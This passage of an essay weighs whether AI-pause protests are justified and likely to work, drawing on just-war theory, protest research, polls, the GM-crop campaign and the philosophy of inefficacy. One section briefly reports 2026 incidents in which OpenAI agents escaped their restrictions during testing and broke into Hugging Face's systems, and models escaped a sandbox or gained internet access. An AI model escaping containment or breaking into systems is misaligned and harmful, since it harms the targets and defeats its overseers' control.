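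McInerney keeps the condition but widens what can satisfy it. Defending others is also a just cause, and he argues that a country can defend others even while losing. It may do so much damage to the invading army that the aggressor cannot attack anyone else. It may also show that victims will fight back even when they suffer terrible losses, which makes the next invasion less tempting to any government watching. Finally, resistance can strengthen the shared belief that states must respect one another's borders. He counts this last effect because it protects people from future invasions, not as a matter of honour.

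There is little evidence that Belgium protected anyone in this way. Germany invaded it again 26 years later, and McInerney concedes that nobody can verify which other wars Belgium's resistance prevented. He replies that its leaders needed only a reasonable belief that fighting would help to protect others. To show that they had one, he cites the Liberal leader Paul Hymans, who told the council that giving way would betray Belgium's duty to Europe. This is a generous standard, because a leader under attack can easily persuade himself that the world will learn from his country's example.

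McInerney does set limits. Resistance may deter nobody if it has too few observers or does the aggressor too little harm. The war must still be proportionate, and if it cannot stop the invader, it should have the informed support of the people who will suffer.

A pause group could adapt his argument and say that a march that fails to stop OpenAI might still teach other companies to expect protests if they train recklessly. But McInerney thinks deterrence matters most between states, because no reliable authority above them keeps order, whereas AI companies operate under governments with courts and police. A few dozen people on a pavement for a morning probably disrupt a company too little to deter it or its rivals. The cases also differ because Belgium's sacrifice could protect people in later wars, but if the pause groups are right about extinction, deterring the next reckless company is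 no use once the first has built a fatal system.

Even on McInerney's wider account, success has to mean protecting people. A place on the agenda would therefore count only to the extent that it made a halt or a useful delay more likely.

### When a delay is worth having

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the labs and independent experts to use the time to develop shared safety protocols, and governments to step in if the labs refused. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects smarter-than-human AI to kill everyone unless something changes, declined to sign. He wrote in TIME that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that the institute was asking for too little.

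A delay of a few months is clearly valuable if somebody uses it to make the later system safer. Suppose a dangerous system will arrive in 20 months and the methods for controlling it in 24. A three-month pause would be one month too short, while a six-month pause would be long enough. Nobody knows either date, so any extra month might be the one that lets the methods arrive in time. But if researchers need the next generation of models to develop those methods, the pause delays the methods too, and they still arrive four months after the system.

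Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks researchers can do a lot with existing models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as believing that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, could greatly reduce the risk. A speaker presenting a draft treaty in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* is less confident about the timing. He points out that some plans allow only a couple of months for safety work, which he thinks might need far longer.

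If nobody uses the time well, a delay only postpones the same outcome. That still has some value, since people who would have died in ten years get another six months, but it also postpones whatever good AI would have done. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. If AI would speed up medicine, a six-month pause would leave more families in that position.

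Competition can shrink a delay too. If the leading company would build the dangerous system in month 20 and its closest rival in month 22, a six-month pause at the leader gains only two months. Unless the rival also slows down, one company's pause gains no more than the rival's lag, and it gains nothing if the two are level. This is one reason experts told Fortune (2026) that no company can credibly slow down alone. A joint pause can also gain less time than it lasts if companies keep buying chips during it and train a much larger system as soon as it ends. PauseAI accepts in its own proposal that a badly designed pause could backfire.

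A stop is binding only if the developer cannot lift it alone, however long it is meant to last. Someone else must set the terms for restarting, check that training has stopped and punish any breach. A legislature could impose a binding moratorium for just six months, while a company could promise to hold back indefinitely and then change its mind. Stop The AI Race complains that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous.

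A voluntary pause might make a binding one harder to get. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Philosophy of AI*, note that partial reforms can weaken a movement's drive, and that a ban on risky research needs support for as long as it is enforced. If supporters mistake a company's brief pause for victory and stop protesting, the movement may lack their support when a legislature is ready to vote.

### Who caused the slowdowns of 2026?

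In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their restrictions during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By the end of the month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development.

A count from 28 July, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026), put the signatories at 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff and 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's. Thezvi also stresses that the letter was about gaining the option to slow down, which is different from using it.

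OpenAI then paused some of its own training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, as Heath reported in August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Anthropic announced that month, in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training again after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. It strengthened its defences during the pause and restarted on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

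Amodei published his call for a slower pace, not a halt, in the same month as that second pause. According to the Indian Express, his two reasons were that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors and that the Hugging Face attack showed what more capable agents might do. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed up with principles for legislation and a list of steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

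Protest is not among these stated reasons, although the timing could suggest otherwise. The September march started outside OpenAI's headquarters on the 17th, and OpenAI's 11-day pause began around the 20th. A campaigner who didn't know about the escaped model might believe that the march had caused the pause. Amodei's essay influenced the march rather than the reverse. Trazzi announced the march after Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had called for government help with pacing, and he gave Washington's failure to respond as the reason for marching.

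The cause of the employees' letter is harder to identify. About 200 people were due to march on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 11 July, less than three weeks before the letter became news, and some employees may have signed partly because they saw the protest. But the Hugging Face attack happened the same month, and Fortune says it appears to have caused widespread alarm inside the companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) links the momentum to unsettling advances in AI capabilities that summer.

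Stop the AI Race's strongest claim of influence concerns Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Protesters asked him in September 2025 to commit to a conditional pause. At Davos the following January, he said he would be open to one, and the campaign concluded in its March announcement, "Public pressure works." The protest may have persuaded him, but he may also have already held this view and stated it when an interviewer asked. Amodei's similar willingness at Davos doesn't show that the protest at DeepMind made no difference, because Anthropic had also had a hunger striker outside its office the previous September.

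Commercial motives and a resignation at Anthropic could also have influenced Amodei, alongside the reasons he gave, when he asked everyone to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that the resignation, which was over safety and widely noticed, had already prepared the public for his message.

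Timing alone cannot show that protest contributed. Stronger evidence would be signatories' accounts of what changed their minds, or internal messages in which executives discussed the marches before they decided. Comparing similar companies would also help if only some had faced protests, but the main developers in San Francisco faced many of the same marches and the same news. Without such evidence, the security incidents are enough to explain OpenAI's pauses. This does not rule out an effect from protest, since a company has little reason to tell protesters that they influenced it. The marches should get no confirmed credit for the slowdowns, though they may have made some employees more willing to speak up.

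Even if the movement deserves full credit for OpenAI's September pause, that pause lasted 11 days at one company, so it delayed the first dangerous system by 11 days at most. The movement's goals did far better on the political agenda, as presidents had to respond to the idea of slowing AI. Alberto reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook".

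### Choosing the goal afterwards

If getting noticed counts as success, almost any protest succeeds, and the success condition rules out almost none. Organisers can also wait to see what happens and then say it was their goal.

It can be hard to tell whether someone has lowered their goal after failing to reach it. The Future of Life Institute's letter asked for an immediate pause and attracted more than 30,000 signatures, but no company paused. Six months later, Max Tegmark, who had organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies. He may well have been telling the truth, but people outside the institute cannot tell whether he had modest hopes all along or adopted them after the letter failed.

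Organisers can avoid this doubt by declaring their goal before the protest and justifying it by that goal alone. A useful declaration identifies who should do what, and by when. "Raise awareness" is too vague unless the group also says whose awareness it wants to raise and how it will measure the change.

Under this rule, a modest goal can justify only a small amount of harm. The simplified proportionality test counts directly caused harm double, so a blockade that does 20 units of harm needs an expected benefit of more than 40. If its declared goal is a day of news coverage worth 10 units, the blockade is unjustified even if the coverage is certain. A march that does 1 unit of harm needs an expected benefit of more than 2, so a one-in-four chance of the same coverage, worth 2.5 units, is enough.

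News coverage of a protest would be worth more if it made a halt more likely. Organisers may count that extra value if they explain beforehand how coverage is supposed to lead to a halt and allow for the chance that it won't. But they may not combine the high probability of getting coverage with the enormous value of a halt. A blockade is not justified merely because it will certainly be on the news and human survival is at stake, even if both claims are true.

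Stop AI came close to this mistake before its sit-in at OpenAI in October 2024. Its press release claimed that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, an organiser gave a more modest aim: to be a thorn in the company's side and draw public attention to its recklessness. He thought that stopping AI would take many communities acting together. Both statements came before the sit-in, so nobody changed the goal afterwards, but they need different defences. To claim the value of stopping AGI, the group has to show that barricades could plausibly stop it. If it claims only attention, it has to show that the attention was worth shutting people out of their workplace and that a march would not have attracted as much.

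Some organisers will object that a movement cannot inspire people with such careful accounting. da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement needs one clear demand to rally behind. They openly distinguish their public demand, a pause, from their ultimate goal of preventing catastrophe and from the purpose of their protests, which is to show politicians how large and serious their support is. This is compatible with the rule, because a crowd can chant for a treaty while the group explains on its website that the march is meant to impress legislators. The march then has to impress legislators enough to justify holding it.

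The rule also lets a group change its goal between protests. Da Rui and Fournes say they would support a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared. Stop the AI Race replaced its demand for pledges with a demand for a city emergency, and announced the change before people marched.

A lucky outcome does not make an unjustified protest justified either. Suppose an executive stuck outside a blockade talks to a protester and decides to cancel a dangerous model. The blockade has done a great deal of good, and historians should give it credit. But if the organisers had planned only to get on the evening news, they still lacked a sufficient reason to keep 200 people from working that morning.

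## Estimating a pause movement's chances

Once organisers have said what they want, from whom and by when, other people can estimate how likely they are to get it. A sensible estimate starts with a base rate, meaning how often similar efforts have succeeded, and then adjusts for how this effort differs. The estimate should be a range, because there has been too little AI protest to support a single number.

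### Campaigns against governments

Stephan and Chenoweth's 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works* compared 323 violent and non-violent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. It counted a campaign as a success if the campaign achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on that outcome. By this measure, major non-violent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent (quoted in Common Dreams, 2008).

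Summaries of the book that followed differ slightly. Its abstract describes non-violent campaigns as "more than twice as effective", while Levine, in the reading notes *Why Civil Resistance Works*, describes them as "nearly twice as likely" to win. In the article's figures, their success rate is just over double that of violent campaigns. In April 2026 Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and corrected tables for the book, which are the better source for exact rates.

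The success rate has also fallen since. In a 2020 article for the Journal of Democracy, Chenoweth reported that non-violent revolutions succeeded about 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 per cent after 2010. Chenoweth attributes the decline partly to movements relying on street demonstrations and neglecting other methods, such as strikes. Pause groups also mostly hold street demonstrations.

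Even the lower rate is a poor guide to a pause movement's chances, because the campaigns in the data aimed to overthrow a government or liberate a territory. (Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019) says the campaigns "resulted in" these outcomes, but that would mean none of them failed.) A mass movement brings down a regime largely by winning over the people the regime depends on. A dictator can't govern if soldiers refuse to shoot and officials stop coming to work. An AI company depends on researchers, investors and chip suppliers, and street protests have little influence over most of them.

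Chenoweth and Stephan also included only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants, so their data omit movements that failed before reaching that size, which inflates the success rate. On the other hand, pause groups in London or San Francisco have some advantages over revolutionary movements. They want to change a policy rather than a regime, and their supporters can march without expecting the police to shoot them.

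The 53 American protest groups that William Gamson studied are a closer match, since they worked within a democracy. About half won new advantages for the people they represented. But groups that wanted to remove their opponents rarely won anything, a discouraging result for Stop AI, which wants governments to disband the AI companies. Most of the 53 groups also wanted something that an American employer or legislature could grant, whereas no single government can grant a worldwide halt. One in two may be a fair starting estimate for a modest domestic demand, but the starting estimate for a worldwide halt should be far lower.

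### Turnout and the 3.5 per cent rule

Campaigners often quote the "3.5 per cent rule", another result from Chenoweth and Stephan's data. According to the encyclopaedia article *Erica Chenoweth*, every campaign in which at least 3.5 per cent of the population actively took part succeeded, and many succeeded with less. Chenoweth has since warned against treating this as a law. The rule describes past campaigns and has exceptions, such as the uprising in Bahrain that began in 2011, which passed the threshold but failed.

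The United Kingdom has about 69 million people, so 3.5 per cent is about 2.4 million. In the United States, with about 340 million, it is 11.9 million.

AI protests are much smaller than this. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that two people came to PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. A protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen. PauseAI and Pull the Plug's march in February 2026 peaked at about 300 people, although Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the discussion afterwards.

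Counts for San Francisco vary more. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* takes its figure for the July march from the San Francisco Chronicle, while RF-News' *San Francisco*, on a German news site, gives about 350 without naming who counted. RF-News also calls it the largest demonstration against AI development in American history, which would mean the March protest was smaller. For November, La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* gives the news agency AFP's figure of about 150, as does the Greek site Enikos.

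| Protest | Turnout | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| London, summer 2025 | A few dozen | Transformer |
| London, 28 February 2026 | About 300 at the peak, 500 over the day | Transformer for the first figure, Pull the Plug for the second |
| San Francisco, March 2026 | Fewer than in July | Inferred from RF-News |
| San Francisco, 11 July 2026 | More than 200, or about 350 | San Francisco Chronicle for the first figure, RF-News for the second |
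| San Francisco, 17 September 2026 | Dozens | Africanews |
| San Francisco, 14 November 2026 | About 150 | AFP, in La Nación |
| London, 21 November 2026 | Hundreds | A News |

The London crowd would have to grow nearly 5,000-fold from the highest of these figures to reach 2.4 million, and the biggest San Francisco crowd 34,000-fold to reach the American threshold.

The table doesn't show steady growth either. "Hundreds" could mean 200 or 900, so the London march in November may have been larger or smaller than the one in February. San Francisco's numbers fell after July, but the September march took place on a Thursday, when many people were at work. The November march was part of a day of rallies in about twenty cities, including Paris, where the organiser counted about 100 people. The total across all the cities would measure the movement better than San Francisco's numbers alone, if anyone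 had reliable counts.

### Measured effects of protest

Large protests often happen when opinion is already shifting, so a change that follows a march may have happened without it. To separate the two, researchers look for something that affects turnout but has no other connection to politics. They often use rain, because it keeps some people at home and nobody chooses where it falls.

The economist Andreas Madestam and three colleagues studied the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held across the country on 15 April 2009. They compared places where it rained that day with similar places where it stayed dry. Dry places had bigger rallies, a stronger local movement afterwards, and more Republican votes in the 2010 elections. Each additional protester led to well over one additional Republican vote. Members of Congress from districts with large rallies also went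 on to vote more conservatively.

Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests of the American civil rights era, between 1960 and 1972. Pasternak cites his work on the damage violence can do, but it also found benefits from peaceful protest. In counties near non-violent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent. For 1968, he used rainfall to estimate the effect of violent protests, and found they probably moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans. So whether a protest helps or harms its cause can depend on its method.

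A more recent British study concerns nonviolent disruption. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a climate group, spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, and to support it more. This suggests that Stop AI's blockades could help PauseAI rather than embarrass it. But the survey had no comparison group of people unaffected by the disruption, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the rainfall studies.

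All three studies support the idea that protest can change opinion or votes, but they give less reason to expect this from a few hundred protesters in London. The Tea Party had hundreds of thousands of people at its rallies and a major party ready to take up its demands, and the civil rights movement had many years of organising behind it. Voters convinced by an AI march may find no candidate who wants a pause.

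### The European campaign against GM crops

The campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe shows what a fairly small movement can do against a profitable new technology. In the mid-1980s most Europeans had never heard of GM crops. The first arrived in March 1996, during the alarm over mad cow disease, and in February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Neither had anything to do with GM crops, but newspapers became more hostile to the technology and campaigners more active. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain.

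Policy followed quickly. In 1997 several governments banned GM crops that the European Union had approved. Friends of the Earth and others pressured supermarkets. The British chain Iceland gave up GM ingredients in March 1998, and other large European chains had followed by the spring of 1999. That June, five countries refused to approve any new GM crops, which was enough to block approvals across the Union for about three years. Even in 2018, European farmers grew GM crops on only about 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

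The campaigners apparently managed this without any marches of tens of thousands of people, and against well-funded opponents. Monsanto, the best-known GM company, spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998. So small crowds and rich opponents do not by themselves make a pause on AI impossible.

But this is a single case, and it attracts attention because the campaign won, so it shows that such a victory is possible but not how often it happens. Some of the campaign's methods would also be hard to justify. Activists destroyed crops in test fields, which made trials more expensive, and the number of European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Most scientists now consider GM crops safe, so Europe might have been better off without the policy the protesters won.

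The campaign also had advantages that the pause groups lack. European governments could each ban a crop without waiting for a treaty, and their rivals gained no military advantage by growing it. Shoppers could easily avoid GM food, while AI is built into so many products that a boycott would be hard to organise. Most importantly, the campaigners had allies in power, including Green parties in several governments. In a survey of 120 experts by Apollo Surveys, 67 per cent said a sympathetic government was at least quite important to a protest movement's success.

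The closest parallel to Europe's moratorium would be a temporary pause led by the United States. The country could act alone for a while because of its control over advanced chips. Judging by the GM case, protest could help bring about such a pause, but probably not soon, because the movement has too few allies in government.

### Public opinion and governments

Americans have told pollsters for years that they would support a pause. In April 2023 YouGov found 69 per cent in favour of a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, while Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked a slightly different question and found 51 per cent in favour. YouGov's figure was 61 per cent that July. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe and controllable,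 or should never be built. The institute campaigns for this position, and respondents may have agreed with it without considering the downsides of a pause.

Support this broad can also be shallow. In a 2023 American survey, fewer than 0.5 per cent of respondents named AI as the most important political issue. But just as few named Medicare or Social Security, which American politicians are very careful about cutting. A better test would be whether people change their vote over AI or write to their representatives about it.

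On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to police themselves. The accord provides for internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, but it is voluntary, cannot be enforced in court, and does not commit anyone to stop training.

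On 14 November, the marchers in San Francisco demanded that Trump and Xi Jinping use their meeting the following week to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, had published a draft of such a treaty in May, modelled on the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Five days after the march, and hours before his talks with Xi, Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

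The two presidents did agree on limits to the military use of AI, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He also said that American labs needed to keep their lead over China. The agreement is about how armies use AI, so both countries can honour it while training models as fast as they like. Still, it addresses a fear that many people share. Research by Social Change Lab, described in Transformer's article on the February march, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

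China sounds more open to international rules. Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But a government can want control over AI without wanting a pause, and Xi had already dismissed Dario Amodei's proposal to slow down. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney went further at the same summit, calling the lack of global governance an "enormous risk", but Canada cannot stop training runs in California or Beijing.

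In Britain the movement has found more sympathy. More than 70 parliamentarians urged the Labour politician Andy Burnham to support international safeguards on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026). Although they called for safeguards rather than a pause, they are the kind of allies that campaigners against GM crops had and the first AI protesters lacked. Such allies are less useful on AI than they were on crops, because a British ban would leave the main developers free to keep training in the United States.

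### From the evidence to a range

One way to estimate a pause movement's chances is to break each goal into steps, give each step a low and a high probability, and multiply. The figures below are only illustrative and use the end of 2028 as the deadline. A reader who disagrees with one of them can replace it and recalculate.

A halt needs at least three things to happen:

1. The American government comes to support a binding worldwide halt. Trump's position makes this unlikely, and his term lasts beyond the deadline, so suppose the chance is between 5 and 20 per cent.
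2. If it does, China agrees to terms that inspectors can check. Suppose 20 to 50 per cent.
3. If both agree, the treaty comes into force and stops training before the end of 2028. The 1968 nuclear treaty took 20 months to come into force after countries began signing it, so suppose 10 to 40 per cent.

Multiplying the low figures gives 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. Multiplying the high figures gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04, or 4 per cent. These results assume that every step is as unlikely, or as likely, as it could reasonably be, so the best estimate is probably between them.

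Suppose the goal is a delay, meaning a stop of at least three months at one leading developer. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training in 2026, but only for weeks. Suppose there is a 5 to 20 per cent chance that a company stops for that long voluntarily, and a 3 to 15 per cent chance that a government forces one to. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is between 8 and 32 per cent. If the same accident would lead to both, the chance is somewhat lower, because they would tend to happen together.

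Agenda-setting is easier, and much of it has already happened, so the goal should be something new, such as a committee of Congress or Parliament holding a hearing on a bill for an enforceable pause. Given the parliamentarians' interest and the year's incidents, a 50 to 90 per cent chance of such a hearing seems reasonable.

These are the chances that each event happens for any reason. The proportionality test counts only the part that protest adds, because a hearing that would take place anyway does not help justify a march. Studies of past movements suggest that protest can have a real effect, but the AI movement is far smaller than those were, and the slowdowns of 2026 have other explanations. Suppose, then, that the movement as a whole accounts for 5% to 25% of each chance.

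| Goal by the end of 2028 | Chance that it happens | Percentage points the movement adds |
|---|---|---|
| Halt: a working worldwide treaty | 0.1 to 4% | 0.005 to 1 |
| Delay: three months at one leading developer | 8 to 32% | 0.4 to 8 |
| Agenda-setting: a hearing on a bill for an enforceable pause | 50 to 90% | 2.5 to 22.5 |

The true lower figure could be zero, or negative if protest puts off more people than it persuades. Even a range this wide can settle some cases. Under the simplified proportionality test, a blockade that does 20 units of harm has to raise the chance of a goal worth 1,000 units by more than 4 percentage points. If the goal is a halt, the blockade fails the test even if it is credited with everything the whole movement might add, which is at most 1 percentage point. Someone who thinks a halt is worth far more than 1,000 units will accept a smaller increase, but must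 still show that a march or a lawsuit wouldn't do as well.

If the goal is a delay, 4 points falls inside the movement's range, so the verdict depends on which part of the range is right and how much of the movement's effect comes from one blockade. It also depends on the value of the delay, because three months at one company is worth much less than a halt. In such a case, a judge should look for better evidence before trusting any number near the middle of the range.

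### Optimists, dismissive opponents and changing odds

Organisers have to believe in their work to keep going, and this can affect their forecasts. In February Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told Transformer that the march would be "tiny compared to what comes next". He had some reason to think so. If "a few dozen" the previous summer meant 40 people, the crowd had grown more than sevenfold in about eight months. The same growth over the next eight months would have brought out more than 2,000 people by November, but journalists reported hundreds. Two or three turnouts are too few to establish exponential growth, especially when the first was so small that one more coachload would have doubled it.

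Aleesa Carbo, an AI researcher who joined the July march, told the San Francisco Chronicle that demonstrations alone might not be enough, but could lead more people to contact their representatives. Researchers could check this modest claim, for example by asking legislators' offices how many letters they received before and after the march.

Opponents make the opposite mistake when they judge a movement's chances only by comparing the size of its crowds with the size of the industry. The GM campaigners would also have looked unlikely to succeed by that measure. Dividing a goal into steps can also make almost anything look impossible. Multiplying a 50 per cent chance across seven steps gives less than 1 per cent, and a critic can always lower the figure by adding more steps. The steps may also affect one another. An American president who wanted a halt would put pressure on China, so the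 second step becomes more likely once the first has happened. Each figure in the chain for a halt therefore assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

Organisers gain if people believe that victory is close, and AI companies and their allies gain if people believe that nobody can stop them, so either side's estimates may be biased. One remedy is to ask a sympathetic outsider and a sceptical one to estimate the probability of each step towards a pause before they see each other's figures. If their disagreement is mainly about China, more argument about turnout won't resolve it.

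The odds can also change fast, as Ukraine's did once it began to fight. In September 2026 tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. They had read about AI agents hacking companies and heard a warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic. Miller told Foot that "suddenly the message clicks". Signing up takes much less effort than marching, and the November turnout suggests most new supporters stayed at home. But PauseAI UK has their addresses and can reach them quickly after the next incident.

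Suppose a serious accident raised the chance of American support for a halt from 10 to 40 per cent. If the chances of the other steps stayed the same, the chance of a halt would quadruple. An organiser may therefore have good reason to build a movement while the odds are poor, so that it is ready when they improve. But she should multiply the improved odds by the chance that such an accident happens in time, and she can't assume that it will leave people able to respond.

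The odds can also get worse. If one company pulls far ahead, or Washington and Beijing come to see AI mainly as a weapon, a treaty becomes harder to reach each month. Organisers can guard against explaining away bad news by writing down in advance what would change their estimate. For example, Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Organisers' estimate of the chance of American support should rise at once if the two leaders open talks there on limiting the training of advanced AI, and fall if Trump again refuses any international limits.

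## What a small group adds to a larger effort

A group of 300 people can decide whether to march on a given Saturday, but they don't control the whole movement. They will not bring about a halt alone, and most of them know it. The contributory defence is the claim that their march is still justified by what it adds to a larger effort.

To test the claim, one compares two futures, one with the march and one without it, in which everybody else does whatever they would have done. The comparison can be written as

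expected value = Δ*p* × *V* − *q* × *L* − *C* − *A*.

Here Δ*p* is the amount by which the march raises the chance of success, and *V* is the value of succeeding. *q* is the chance that the march sets the cause back, and *L* is the loss if it does. *C* stands for direct costs, such as fares, police time and delays to drivers. *A* is the value of the best thing the same people could have done instead. The marchers' own time belongs in *A*, since putting it in *C* as well would count it twice.

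Suppose the goal is worth 1,000 units and the march raises the chance of achieving it by half a percentage point, which is worth 5 units. There is also a 0.1 per cent chance that the march sets the cause back by 1,000 units, an expected loss of 1 unit. Direct costs are another 1 unit, and the marchers would have achieved 2 units by spending the afternoon phoning legislators instead. That leaves 1 unit in favour of marching. But if the chance of a setback is 0.3 per cent, the total falls to minus 1 and the marchers should phone legislators instead.

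A march that bothers nobody can pass the proportionality test and still fail this one because it wastes the marchers' time. Such a march is unwise but wrongs no one. A blockade with a positive total may still wrong the people it shuts out, so it must also pass the proportionality test.

*A* varies a lot from person to person. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a field that has historically worked behind the scenes, through jobs at the leading AI companies, in government and at think tanks. Someone who could brief a minister that afternoon gives up more by marching than a student with nothing planned. Still, a march takes only a few hours, and few people would otherwise be meeting a minister on a Saturday.

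Dividing up the credit for a victory can misstate what a small group added. A group that supplied 5 per cent of a winning movement's marchers might claim 5 per cent of the victory. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which five people together save 25 lives, although four of them could have saved everyone. Dividing the credit equally gives each person five lives, which would justify the fifth rescuer in joining even if she could have gone elsewhere and saved someone who then died. But she added nothing to the rescue, and by joining it she left that person to die.

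### Kagan's chickens

The hard part of the formula is Δ*p*. A government that ignores 5,000 protesters will probably ignore 5,300, so the extra 300 seem to achieve nothing. Kagan's answer to this kind of worry starts with the example of buying meat at a supermarket.

A butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold about 25. A shopper who doesn't know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds, so her purchase adds one chicken on average, even though most purchases seem to make no difference to how many chickens farmers raise. If the crate held 100, her chance would be 1 in 100 and the order would be for 100 birds, so the average would still be one.

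Kagan points out that whether a customer makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on being the 25th in the queue. If the total is exactly 50, every one of the 50 customers made a difference, because the second crate would have stayed at the farm if any one of them had bought nothing. If the total is 67, none of the customers made a difference, not even the 50th.

The same reasoning can apply to protest. Suppose policy shifts a step towards a pause at every 10,000 participants, and nobody knows how close the total is to the next step. Without the 300, the total is equally likely to fall anywhere between two steps. The 300 complete a step if the others leave it between 1 and 300 people short, which happens in 300 cases out of 10,000, or 3 per cent. If a step is worth 1,000 units, the march has an expected value of 30 units before costs. This equals the 300 people's share if the value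 of a step is divided equally among the 10,000 people it takes.

Now suppose everyone knows that only 500 people will take part, including the 300. The total will be far below 10,000 with or without the 300, so the 3 per cent chance becomes zero.

Kagan accepts this. He imagines a lobby group phoning him with proof that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. If he buys one too, the total will be 67 and the butcher will order no more than he otherwise would, so the expected harm of his purchase is nil. *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) reaches the same conclusion about a person who knows that everyone else will bring about a bad outcome whatever she does. Joining an effort that is certain to fail would be "delusional", and a moral theory is not flawed for excusing her from it.

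### How far away is the next step?

Real organisers usually know more than Kagan's shopper but less than the Friends of Chicken Consumption. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that they usually know enough that the calculation no longer holds.

His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. If he ever sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next time. This is a real tipping point, and on Kagan's reasoning each buyer has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing Richard to print another 5,000 shirts. But the true chance is close to zero, because he has never sold more than 16,000 in a month.

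The unsold shirts are what Budolfson calls a buffer, slack that absorbs small changes. He thinks supply chains are full of them. Supermarkets throw meat away or sell it for dog food, and ranchers decide how many cattle to raise based mostly on their land and budgets. A buffer can matter even if it is smaller than Richard's, as long as it is reliable. The chance of changing the outcome then depends less on how many people are involved than on how far the total is likely to be from a tipping point.

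Politics has buffers too. A legislator may wait for a second poll, or for her party leader, before she reacts to a crowd. Reported counts of the San Francisco march in July 2026 differed by as many as 150 people, so a minister reading about it could hardly have noticed whether another 50 had come. These buffers weaken the case for joining a march more than the case for organising one, because the march looks the same if one person stays at home but doesn't happen if the organisers cancel it.

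Budolfson's objection is serious for the pause groups, whose recent marches in London and San Francisco have drawn hundreds of people at most. If the first step really is at 10,000, the 3 per cent figure is wrong, because it comes from assuming that we don't know something anyone can look up.

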